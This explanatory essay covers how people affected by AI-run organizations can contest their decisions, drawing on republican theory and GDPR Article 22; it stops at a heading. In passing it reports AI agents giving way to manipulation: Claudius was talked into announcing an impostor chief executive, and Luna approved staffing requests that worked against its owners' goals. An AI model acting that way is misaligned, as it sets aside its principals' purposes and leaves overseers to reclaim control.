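# Contestability by Design: How People Affected by AI-Run Organizations Can Challenge Their Decisions, and Whether That Keeps Humans in Charge

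## What it means to contest a decision made by an AI-run organization

Contestability by design is the practice of building an automated decision system, and the organization around it, so that the people it affects can challenge its decisions and get the wrong ones changed. It extends the long-standing practices of appealing court judgments and filing complaints against public offices. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a comparable right to challenge some decisions that software makes alone. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) notes that most academic work on the subject comes from specialists in human-computer interaction, design and public law. The standard cases are decisions about jobs, credit and access to services. AI agents are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, and the subject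 has widened since they began to run small businesses.

One of these businesses is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop whose manager is an agent named Luna. To hire staff, Luna wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and invited 20 candidates to a phone interview, according to Good Morning America. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, recalled that Luna made some offers about three minutes into a call and rejected others with very good resumes. Suppose that a rejected applicant thinks Luna misjudged her, and that no person at the company ever considered her application. She wants to contest the decision, which means claiming that it is wrong and demanding that someone reconsider it and change it if she is right.

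*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarizes a list of requirements for contesting a decision that Lyons and colleagues drew up in 2021. Someone has to notify her of the decision and tell her that she may challenge it. She needs an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review that the challenge triggers. The organization also has to decide in advance which decisions are open to challenge, who may challenge them, who is accountable and what kind of review applies. Accountability and review are the hard requirements to meet in her case, because the shop's manager is the agent that turned her down, and a complaint to the manager would go back to that agent.

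### How far an organization can be AI-run

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, with few or no humans between its goals and its actions. Organizations can move toward this by degrees. A company may automate one function, such as screening CVs, and leave everything else to managers. It may let software manage people, as when a delivery platform's system assigns jobs to couriers, rates them and suspends their accounts, while executives still set pay and policy. Or it may let AI agents run a whole business or office, including deciding what to buy, what to charge and whom to employ. Most of the evidence about contesting automated decisions comes from human-directed organizations that have automated some of their decisions, so applying it to businesses like Andon Market requires inference.

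The documented cases of AI agents running a whole operation are small, and humans kept considerable control in each. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set one up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in 2025. In the first phase, described in *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop for about a month under human-written instructions that cast it as the owner. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the second phase, by which time the shop had branches in New York and London. The shopkeeping agent, Claudius, now had an AI chief executive above it and an AI colleague that designed merchandise. Anthropic still withheld the payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a human before making purchases. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents out of trouble with customers. At one point staff persuaded Claudius to announce that one of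 their colleagues had won election as the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

Andon Market gives its agent, Luna, more autonomy. Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the company's AI-run operations as having no human "decision-makers". It adds that the shop workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, the founders put $100,000 in an account and gave Luna a single instruction, to turn the money into a profitable business. Andon Labs researchers evaluate the messages Luna sends to staff. They also signed the lease, and the company's operations team still approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise.

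In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker, the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had lost track of an attendance policy it had written. According to *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*, in the Telugu-language outlet Sakshi, human staff reminded Luna of the policy and told it to look again at the worker's performance. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans carried it out. A worker who wanted to contest the decision would have a legal employer to address, which the rejected applicant does not.

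The best-known case in government is Albania's Diella, an AI system with the title of "minister", though so far people still make the decisions. Prime Minister Edi Rama put Diella in his cabinet in September 2025, and the plan at the time was to entrust it with all decisions on public tenders (The Journal, *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*). A year later, the head of the country's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been drafted (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). A minister has since named autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement (Albania's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). Rama has also presented a new model of centralized purchasing, in which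 technology would support every step of the process but people would still make the decisions, according to the official summary (same agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

### Four things that are not a contest

Short of a hearing, the rejected applicant would most likely get an explanation from Andon Labs of why Luna rejected her, which wouldn't oblige anyone to do anything about it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that contestability goes beyond explanation because the person also needs a channel through which to intervene and get an acknowledgment of wrongdoing and possibly a correction. Rama, for example, said of Diella that losing bidders will be able to follow the process and check every page of it by hand, in remarks that appear in Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. That is a lot of transparency, but a bidder who finds a mistake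 still needs a body that must hear her and can cancel the award.

Information can be useful without being an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a figure for how uncertain a model was about someone's case does not explain the decision, but may help that person show that it should be overturned.

A person who contests a decision suspects that a decision already made was wrong. Recourse, by contrast, is advice about what a person could change to get a better decision next time, and it is given on the assumption that the model judged correctly. In Huang and Grote's example, applicants rejected by a hiring model learn that one more internship would have got them an interview. Recourse depends on cooperation, whereas a contest is adversarial, and the organization may have reasons to hide the error, since admitting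 it could damage trust or bring liability. Information that is useless for recourse can be valuable for a contest. Huang and Grote mention an applicant who would have got an interview had she been three years younger. She can't act on that, but it gives her strong grounds for a challenge, at least where age is not an admissible reason to refuse someone a job.

Oversight by a supervisor differs from contestation in who starts it and on whose behalf. Andon Labs' researchers read Luna's messages because they want to know how their experiment is going, and Anthropic's overseers removed the impostor chief executive without any customer asking them to. Such supervision may happen to protect the people an organization affects, but it can also work against them. If Sakshi's account is right, the late worker lost the job because humans were supervising Luna, which had usually let lateness pass. Entrepreneur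 reports that staff arrived late 27 times and that Luna responded each time with some version of "no worries".

A person can also refuse automated processing and insist that a human handle her case from the start. This gets her a different decision-maker, but nobody has to say whether the automated decision was wrong, and the system stays the same for everyone else. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* still counts rejecting AI among the practices of contestation. This view has some merit when a group refuses a system publicly and gives its reasons, but an individual who quietly opts out has made no claim that anyone must answer.

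An agent can give way easily without being contestable. At Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. This helped customers who pushed, but a refund won by persistence does not show whether the price was wrong, and a customer with a sound complaint who was too polite to persist might have paid in full.

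### Narrow and broad definitions

Scholars disagree about how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote defend a narrow definition, in which contestability means giving a person information she can use as grounds for demanding that a decision about her be revoked. They use "revoked" to cover several remedies, including review, correction, reconsideration and rerunning the procedure. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, which they distinguish from the higher standard for overturning the decision. Their challenger is a layperson, possibly with expert help, who faces one unfavorable decision. For simplicity, they assume that no human took part in making it. They concede that this is unrealistic in many fields where rules require a human in the process, but the assumption fits an AI-run organization quite well.

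Huang and Grote treat whether the model should be in use at all as a separate question, which they call justification. Experts validate and audit the model, the public receives assurance that they have done so, and the developers and authorities must show that the model is reliable. Huang and Grote separate the two questions because justifying a model's use on a whole population can require something very different from what one person needs to understand and contest the decision about her, and designers who confuse them may build the wrong safeguards.

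The broad definition they reject comes from Alfrink and colleagues, who see contestability as protection against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate or unjust decision-making. In their account, it works by keeping human intervention possible within a continuing relationship between the people affected by decisions and the people in control. Their design framework therefore covers a system's whole life, from the first business case to monitoring after release. Marco Almada, whose work *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* also discusses, would let people contest the hypotheses and design choices behind a system at each stage of its development, before it has made decisions about anyone. That 2025 article proposes a still broader view. It treats contestation as a social practice with its own motives and customs, akin to whistleblowing and quality control, and examines what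 sort of organizational culture makes it possible.

Suppose Luna has a rule against hiring anyone with a university degree and rejects an applicant because of it. On the narrow view, the applicant can demand a review of her own rejection, and she has a case if Luna misread her CV or if the law forbids the criterion. If the rule is foolish but lawful, and Luna applied it accurately, her complaint is about justification, which is for the experts to handle. On the broad view, she could challenge the rule itself, and so could people who had not applied yet.

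The narrow view sets a standard that one can check an organization against, while the broad view risks counting almost any safeguard as contestability. But the narrow view relies on competent people elsewhere to look after the rules, and an AI-run organization may have very few such people. This is a strong reason to let people contest such an organization's rules as well as its decisions, while keeping the distinctive parts of Huang and Grote's account, the claim of error and the demand for a remedy.

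Huang and Grote also differ with *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* over the burden of proof. They leave it to the person affected to detect the error, while the 2025 article holds that the operator should have to demonstrate that the decision was fair. Huang and Grote's low threshold for review narrows this disagreement, because the applicant might only have to raise a serious doubt before the organization had to defend its decision.

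### Human control and the organization's course

Broad definitions of contestability rely heavily on human intervention, but a person who approves whatever a system proposes has intervened without controlling anything. The standard of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, addresses this problem. It requires that an automated system respond to human reasons and that a human be able to bear responsibility for what it does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out these two conditions in an influential 2018 analysis.

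They call one condition tracking, which means that the system's behavior responds to the relevant human reasons and changes when those reasons, or the facts bearing on them, change. Luna failed to meet this condition. Its founders wanted a profitable shop, but Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the doors. A system can meet the tracking condition without anyone watching each decision, and it can fail to meet the condition even when someone is watching.

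The other condition, tracing, holds when one can trace the system's behavior to at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. ABC Color reports that Albania never designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. DW describes Rama as directly responsible for the virtual minister. Even if he is, that alone would not satisfy the tracing condition if Diella one day awarded a contract. He, or someone else in the chain, would also have to understand how the system ranks bids and what it is likely to get wrong.

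A successful challenge could help with both conditions, since it puts a human reason in front of the organization and makes some person answer for the result. But it usually concerns one decision, not the organization's purposes, rules and thresholds or the direction in which its conduct moves over time. At Andon Market, two founders chose the purpose, profit, and Luna wrote the attendance policy and set the bar for hiring. The rejected applicant could win her review and get the job without changing any of these. Enough reversals might force the shop to change its hiring bar, or it might go on making exceptions for people who complain and apply the same bar to everyone else. The central question about contestability by design is whether contestation keeps an organization under human direction or corrects single errors while its purposes and rules go unexamined.

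## The argument from non-domination

Even if an AI-run organization treats everyone well and makes few errors, it may owe the people it deals with a procedure for challenging its decisions. The best-developed argument for this comes from republicanism, a school of political philosophy that defines freedom as having no master. Philip Pettit, its leading living exponent, set out the theory in *Republicanism* (1997) and applied it to democratic government in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He writes mostly about states, employers and spouses, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to AI-run organizations.

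### The kindly master

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a slave's dependence on a master's will. The Romans held that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. On the rival view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, points out that a slave whose master never interferes has negative liberty, even though he will probably fit his behavior to what the master wants.

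Pettit calls the slave's condition domination. In a formula from 1996 that Hamilton quotes, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. An agent interferes with a choice when it removes an option, replaces it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. It can interfere at will when nothing checks its power. Older writers called such a power arbitrary. Pettit warns that the word describes the power and does not condemn its use, so a power can be arbitrary even if every use of it so far has been sensible. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, getting access to material resources and making contracts, which people need to flourish in their society.

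Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. Because she can speak only with the employer's permission, the employer is still in control.

Suppose that AI agents run a company that holds the mortgages on most of the homes in a small town. The company charges fair rates, waives fees for borrowers who fall ill, and has never called in a loan without good cause. But its contracts let it raise any borrower's rate or call in any loan at its discretion, and no one can make it reconsider. In Pettit's terms, this power means that the company dominates the town. A borrower may decide not to criticize the company in the local paper, even though it has never punished anyone for doing so.

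On Pettit's account, the borrowers have a complaint even if the lender will never mistreat them. He argues that the possibility of some agent acquiring power over you should worry you only as much as it is likely, but that when an agent already has that power, you can also object to living under it. A perfect record might bring the chance of mistreatment by the lender close to zero, but the lender could still call in the loan whenever it chose.

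The argument depends on whether this additional complaint has any weight. Pettit claims that dependence on another's goodwill is bad in itself, and his main support is the judgment, which most people share, that the kindly master's slave is not free. Someone who cares only about how often people are harmed will see nothing left to fix once the lender behaves well. They might still worry about an AI-run lender, because its owners could replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight and borrowers could then infer little from its past conduct, but that worry is about the probability of harm.

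### From uncontrolled power to a duty

Set out step by step and applied to organizations, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent dominates a person to the extent that it can interfere at will in her basic liberties.
2. Whether it can interfere at will depends on what controls its power, and not on how well it treats her.
3. Domination makes people less free, and those who can reduce it have a duty to do so.
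4. They can reduce it by taking the agent's power away or by bringing that power under the control of the people subject to it.
5. Some organizations have powers that are too useful to take away.
6. People do not control an organization's power unless they can challenge its decisions and get the wrong ones changed.
7. Therefore, those who are able to do so have a duty to make the power of such organizations contestable.

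The first premise applies more easily to some of the lender's powers than to others. Calling in a mortgage attaches a heavy penalty to staying in one's home, so it clearly counts as interference. Refusing a new loan is harder to count as interference, since it leaves the applicant where she was. Jonne Maas, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, avoids this difficulty in *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025) by also counting it as interference when an agent could provide the means to someone's goal and chooses not to. On that definition almost every refusal interferes with someone, including a shop's refusal to give a discount, so the argument relies heavily on the limit to basic liberties to exclude such cases.

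To control a lender's power, borrowers must be able to challenge its decisions, even if the law forbids it to call in loans without cause. If no borrower can take the lender to court, the lender can choose whether to obey the law. Pettit regards law as the main protection against domination by other citizens and by companies, but his account of legal protection includes the power to bring offenders to court, as well as self-help such as striking or filing for divorce. A regulator who could override the lender at will wouldn't solve the problem either, because the regulator would then dominate the borrowers.

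The duty has limits. Pettit asks only for enough protection from other people's power to pass what he calls the eyeball test. People pass it when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Trivial penalties are compatible with this, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may restrain the powerful without legal enforcement. An AI-run shop that overcharges for crisps therefore probably has no duty to provide a tribunal for its customers.

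Contestability also would not stop the lender from foreclosing. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks a friend for locking up the drink. If the alcoholic can get the key back on terms he set himself, the friend interferes with him without dominating him. Similarly, the lender could call in a loan without dominating the borrower if it acted under rules that she and the other borrowers controlled. Being able to challenge decisions is only part of such control. Pettit calls this power editorial and pairs it with an authorial power, exercised mainly through elections. Critics such as John McCormick and Ian Shapiro doubt that the two together give ordinary people enough control.

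### What a challenge needs, and when it amounts to control

In *Republicanism*, Pettit lists three preconditions for contesting what a government does. Challengers need reasons on which to base an objection, a way to voice it, and a forum that responds.

He uses "basis" to mean that officials decide by weighing considerations that other people can dispute. He contrasts this with bargaining, in which only those who have something to offer or withhold can get a result changed. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent was closer to bargaining, because it gave way to customers who pushed. A lender that relies on statistical patterns has a different problem. *Machine learning and power relations* (Maas, 2022) describes a loan algorithm that compares new applications with old ones. If most applicants with a certain postal code failed to get a loan, the algorithm learns to reject others with that code, and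 its own rejections may then enter its training data. An applicant can object that her postal code is irrelevant to whether she will repay, but her objection will not succeed unless the lender has committed to deciding on relevant grounds. To meet the precondition, the town's lender would have to state in advance which considerations justify raising a rate or calling in a loan, so that borrowers could hold it to them.

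Voice is probably the easiest precondition for an AI-run organization to meet. The lender can have an agent take complaints at any hour and in any language, at almost no cost. But Pettit wants channels for complaint to be open to people from every part of society, and a borrower who never learns that the lender has reclassified her as a risk can't use them.

The lender fails outright on the forum, because a complaint goes to the agents that made the decision, or perhaps to another copy of the same model working under the same instructions. The borrower may get a courteous and thorough answer, but nobody independent of the lender decides whether she is right.

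*On the People's Terms* adds a stricter standard, because a government may hear objections and even give in to many of them without its citizens controlling it. Pettit requires their control to be individualized, unconditioned and efficacious.

Control is individualized when each person shares in it on equal terms. If the lender dropped an unpopular fee after half the town protested, that would show that the borrowers had some influence as a group. But a borrower whose neighbors disliked her, or whose problem nobody else shared, would have no part in that influence.

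Control is unconditioned when it does not depend on the willingness of the powerful to go along with it. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) describes Elon Musk's first months as owner of Twitter, when people had considerable influence over the company but not unconditioned control. Twitter briefly banned a number of journalists and let them back after widespread criticism and a poll in which most voters favored restoring them. Musk also promised to abide by a poll on whether he should step down as head of the company. More than 17 million people voted, 57.5% of them for him to go, and he gave up the post a few months later. But he had chosen to hold the polls and to honor them, and he still owned the company. The lender's borrowers would be in the same position if the lender set up an appeals process that its owners could delete.

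Control is efficacious when it is strong enough to shape what the powerful decide. Pettit checks for this with the tough-luck test, which he returns to in the 2026 paper. Suppose the state decides to build a prison near your home. If you share equally in an adequate system of control, you have good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, and not necessarily the result of an ill or indifferent will. The system passes even if some officials were hostile to you, as long as its proper operation would have produced the same decision without their hostility.

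An AI-run lender's more likely fault is indifference. Suppose it uses a formula to raise a borrower's rate. If she and others could have challenged the formula with someone who had the authority to change it, she may reasonably call the result bad luck. But suppose the lender reverses a third of the decisions that people appeal and lets nobody change the formula. Many borrowers will be better off, but those who lose have no reason to think that anyone had to consider their interests when the lender wrote the formula.

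Pettit devised these requirements for the state, which people can hardly escape, whereas a borrower can sometimes refinance elsewhere. A lender with many competitors dominates its customers less and may have weaker obligations to them. But the lender in the example holds most of the mortgages in town, and people with poor credit may find no other lender.

### Whose power is it?

The borrowers have to know who holds a power before they can gain control over it. In an AI-run lender, the holder could be the AI system, the organization as a whole, or the people who own and build it.

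Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram (2022) that AI systems can't dominate anyone because algorithms have no will. They argue that replacing officials with algorithms may even reduce domination, since it removes human discretion and the biases that come with mood, hunger and pride. They add the condition that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the algorithm's decisions and the algorithm does not simply pass on the will of its creators.

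The claim that algorithms have no will is more convincing for some systems than for others. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He distinguishes plan-taking agents, which have a ready response to each of a limited number of situations, from plan-making agents, which work out what to do in an open-ended range of situations. A credit-scoring model barely qualifies as either, since it only returns a number and pursues no goal. Luna, which was told only to make a profit and produced job listings and staff rules, looks much more like a plan-maker.

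Pettit adds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power. An AI lending agent that lists "call in the loan" among its options represents its power in some sense. But if awareness has to be conscious, nobody can currently show that the agent has it.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) describes the AI as having arbitrary power over the people subject to it. In her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, she explains that this wording is shorthand, because no one can separate what a system does from the people who develop, deploy and interpret it.

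The organization itself is a more familiar candidate. Pettit holds that collective bodies can dominate people, and he gives the example of a local council with the power to discriminate against the residents of one neighborhood. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List argued that a group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose that three loan officers may approve a loan only if the applicant's income is steady and her payment record is clean. Anna thinks only the income is steady, Ben thinks only the record is clean, and Carla thinks both conditions are met. Anna and Ben would therefore refuse the loan. But if the group votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and it approves a loan that most of its members would have refused. The decision belongs to the group and its procedure, and it would be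 odd to blame any one officer for it.

Treating the lender as the dominator has practical advantages, since a company keeps its name and assets when it replaces its model, and a court can give it orders. But an AI-run lender may not be a group in Pettit's sense. In the groups he describes, members share a goal, and each plays a part because everyone expects the others to play theirs. A lender that consists of one model and a company registration has no such members. It may be better understood as a single artificial agent with a legal identity.

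### Maas's case against the developers

Maas directs her criticism mainly at the people behind the system. In *Machine learning and power relations*, she divides those involved into developers, users and end-users. Developers include managers and consulted experts as well as programmers. Users are the organizations that deploy the system, such as banks, and end-users are the people it assesses.

Maas then draws on Cristiano Castelfranchi, a theorist of social power, who holds that if one person needs another's action to reach a goal, the second has power over the first. An applicant who wants a loan needs the bank's approval, which now runs through the algorithm, so she depends on the people who designed and deployed it. Those people are also largely unaccountable. The algorithm learns from data, which weakens the link between what its designers did and how it behaves, and it is opaque, which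 makes it hard to tell why it rejected someone. Maas sees domination in this combination of superior power and lack of accountability.

Maas claims only that this creates a potential for domination, which comes in degrees. The potential is greater if there is only one bank, or if the applicant needs the money to support her family rather than as extra. Appointing someone at the bank to be responsible for everything the system produces makes it smaller. Maas responds to the objection that any single programmer's influence is negligible by arguing that the power belongs collectively to everyone who shapes the system.

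Maas's case is hard to reconcile with Pettit's definitions. She notes that credit-scoring systems often use open-source code written by people with no connection to the bank. These contributors have no common plan and mostly don't know that the bank exists, so by Pettit's standards they aren't an agent that could dominate anyone. The system's unpredictability makes the developers harder to hold responsible, as Maas says, but it also prevents them from making the system reject a particular applicant at will, and domination requires that kind of power.

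The charge fits the owners of an AI-run lender much better. They may know nothing about an individual borrower, but they can change the agents' goals, replace the agents or shut the business down. There are then two powers to control, the agents' power to call in a particular loan and the owners' power to decide what sort of lender it is. A borrower who can make the agents reconsider gains some control over the first power but none over the second.

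Maas proposes remedies that go beyond appeals. She rejects giving everyone equal power over AI systems as unrealistic, since not everybody has the knowledge or ambition to develop them, and turns instead to accountability. She wants outside auditors because she doubts companies can be trusted to check themselves. She also wants the people affected to take part in design, where they could contest choices before the system has judged anyone.

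In the dissertation she concludes that voluntary participation is not enough, because developers then decide whom to invite and what to do with the advice. She cites the EU's AI Act, which refers to involving stakeholders "when relevant" or "where appropriate". She proposes that the law require an independent party in the design process to advise on whom to include and to check that developers take the input seriously. Developers would have to disclose what they heard and how they used it, and participants could object to how developers treated their input. She also suggests exploring other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives that belong to workers and other stakeholders.

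These proposals address the owners' power more directly than an appeals process does, and cooperative ownership would transfer part of that power to the people affected. Participation in design has a weakness specific to AI-run organizations, because an agent such as Luna can write new rules after the system goes into use. Borrowers who had approved every feature of the lender's agents at launch would still have had no say in the rules the agents wrote a year later.

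### Domination by structures

Some republicans think that looking for a dominator is a mistake. Hoeksema starts from the power of owners like Musk, but his dissertation pursues a radical republicanism that looks beyond the tech giants to domination through infrastructure and social structures. People often can't take a full part in modern life without using digital infrastructure that a few companies own. Replacing an owner can leave that dependence in place, so Hoeksema is interested in digital commons and democratic group ownership.

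The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke (2020), whose argument Maas discusses, supports this point with the example of a mugger in a park. Most republicans would say that the mugger dominates the victim. Gädeke disagrees if the victim can go to the police and expect them to act, because the mugger has then merely seized an opportunity. She speaks of domination only when the mugging reflects the victim's standing in society, as it does when the victim is a woman and the police don't take women seriously. Closing the park at night would prevent muggings there without improving women's position. Pettit maintains that even an opportunistic mugger dominates the victim.

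Getting the lender to restore one borrower's rate would be like closing the park. The borrower would still live in a society that lets companies put untested systems in charge of people's homes. Maas finds the root of digital domination in this economic order, which lets innovators release new products first and leaves regulators to catch up. She infers that everyone in a digital society is dominated, including people whom no such system has yet judged, because the next innovation may affect them. That conclusion goes too far if Pettit's distinction between kinds of possibility is sound. People whom some future system might harm are at risk of domination, which is a reason for regulation, but nobody yet has the power over them that the lender has over its borrowers.

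Pettit also replies to the broader objection. He agrees that many injustices have no culprit, and he thinks the urge to find one can distract people from rebuilding their institutions. He says a complaint still needs an addressee, but that may be a bystander who can put things right, usually the state. The borrowers can therefore contest the law that allows lenders to write such contracts, without first proving that anyone wronged them. On this view, people can still use contestation to respond to structural domination, but only through legislatures, courts and public campaigns. The lender's own appeals process can't change the law or the economy that gave the lender its power.

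### Inferiority or unfreedom

The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a more radical criticism in *The Pecking Order* (2023), arguing that republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In his view, people object to inferiority, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Only individual human beings can rank above someone in this way, and Kolodny calls thinking of a person as inferior to a collective body a kind of category mistake. The same reasoning presumably covers an AI system. A borrower who depends on software rather than on a banker who enjoys her deference might then have less to complain about. She could still object to her standing relative to the lender's owners, since Kolodny says the state is other people once the robes and badges come off, and one could say much the same of a company.

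Kolodny also argues that domination, as republicans define it, is inescapable. Any group of people could in principle join forces against you, so every such group would already dominate you. If citizens combined to check the state, they would become a new, unchecked power over each individual.

Pettit answered in a September 2026 paper for a seminar at New York University. He allows that inferiority is a real ill and that the two ideals draw on the same examples, including slavery and caste. But he argues that people under a master will surely complain first of their vulnerability to the master's power, and only then of their rank. He also thinks that Kolodny's ideal requires too little of the powerful. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. As Pettit reads Kolodny's account, the problem would disappear without any change in the law if Torvald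 were sufficiently well-meaning or Nora sufficiently defiant.

Pettit answers the charge that domination is everywhere by arguing that people who might form a group are not yet an agent with power over anyone. He answers the worry about the power of citizens who check the state by describing those citizens as a plan-taking team. Drivers who all follow the rules of the road together prevent collisions, but they have no joint plan that would let them attack cyclists. Similarly, citizens can limit a government through elections, courts and protest without gaining a general power to persecute a fellow citizen.

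This last reply suggests limiting the powers of any panel that hears complaints against an AI-run lender. A panel that could only confirm or cancel the lender's decisions, on grounds set in advance, would check the lender without gaining much power of its own over borrowers. If the panel could impose whatever terms it liked on anyone, it would dominate the town too.

Pettit's argument is stronger than Kolodny's in the case of the lender. Kolodny may well explain why a refusal from a machine can feel less humiliating than one from a banker, but the borrower can lose her house either way. His theory also leaves more room for voluntary solutions, which are inadequate on Pettit's argument. If the lender opened a complaints desk and reversed every decision that turned out to be mistaken, borrowers would get better decisions, but they would still depend on the lender's willingness to keep the desk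 open and act on its findings. To be free of domination, they would need power over the lender through a forum that the lender could not close or overrule. That forum would also need authority over the contract terms that let the lender call in a loan at its discretion.

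## The legal right to contest an automated decision

A borrower in the EU has some of the power that the AI-run lender's customers lacked. If a company uses software alone to make an important decision about her, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives her a right to contest it, and the company can't take that right away. If the company ignores her, she can sue or complain to a data protection authority, which can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 22 contains few rules on how the company must reconsider its decision, and a company can comply only if it has a person able to reconsider it.

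### Article 22 step by step

*Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, on GDPR.eu, opens with a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines from 2018, give cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's preamble mentions recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right therefore covers refusals, even though they are hard to treat as interference in Pettit's sense.

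A decision can still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve". Under the same guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A more serious gap is that the GDPR protects only human beings. If an EU government let an AI minister award public contracts, as Albania once planned for Diella, a construction company that lost a tender would have no claim under Article 22.

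Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* reads the opening words of Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, though they could also mean that a person has to object first. The EU Court of Justice also read them as a prohibition in 2023. A company therefore needs an exception before it starts making the automated decisions the article covers, whether or not anyone complains. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists the three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or EU or national law authorizes it.

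The lender would probably rely on its contracts and would have to show that automation was necessary for them. The 2018 guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, so automation doesn't qualify if the company could achieve the same end by less intrusive means. Consent would also be difficult to rely on, because it has to be freely given, and a borrower in a town with one main lender may have little choice. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

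A company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide the safeguards in paragraph 3. At a minimum, the borrower can obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express her point of view and contest the decision. The controller is whoever determines why and how to use the data, here the lender, so she can make a person at the lender look at her case. If the company relies on a law instead, that law must set out suitable safeguards of its own.

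The GDPR does not define what it means to contest a decision. The reviewer might decide the case afresh, or only check that the software had the right data and applied its formula correctly. Suppose the lender raised a borrower's rate partly because of her postal code. If the postal code on file is correct, a check for errors will confirm the increase, but a fresh decision could take into account her perfect payment record. The 2018 guidelines favor a fresh decision, since they call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, but they do not bind the courts.

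Article 22 sets no deadline for the review either. Under a general GDPR rule, the lender has one month to tell the borrower what it has done about her request, and it can extend this by two months in complex cases. The decision stands in the meantime, so she may have to pay the higher rate, and if the lender has called in her loan, she could lose her house because of the delay.

The reviewer does not have to be independent of the lender. Authorities and courts are independent, but their job is to enforce data protection law. They can find that the lender gave the borrower no hearing or used false data about her. They would not normally decide, on data protection grounds alone, that a sensible lender would have left her rate unchanged.

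Article 22 also doesn't require the lender to change the underlying rule. If the borrower wins, the lender has to change her rate, but the article doesn't require it to look at other borrowers with the same postal code. A data protection authority can order a company to change or stop its processing, and could use that power against the formula, but the borrower generally can't insist that it do so.

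### When a score is a decision

Many companies act on scores they buy from others, which makes it hard to tell who decided. The Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ wanted to know what data the agency held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

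SCHUFA argued that it had not made a decision. Accepting that would have left OQ with nobody to question, because the lender that had made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The referring German court had found that a low score led to the refusal of a consumer loan almost every time.

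The Court did not say how heavily a company must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A bank that regularly lends to people with low scores after looking at their bank statements is probably not covered, but many cases will be less clear. For an AI-run lender that buys its risk scores, the judgment could give borrowers two companies to challenge, which is useful if the lender's agents take the purchased score as given.

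The judgment is also relevant to decisions that an AI system recommends and people carry out, as happened when Luna recommended dismissing a worker at Andon Market. If the shop had been in the EU and the humans had simply followed Luna's advice, the dismissal would arguably have been Luna's decision. But SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the Court did not rule on how one organization divides its work between software and staff. The humans at Andon Labs had reportedly told Luna to look again at the worker's record, so the company could argue that they took a real part in the decision.

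### The explanation a person needs in order to contest

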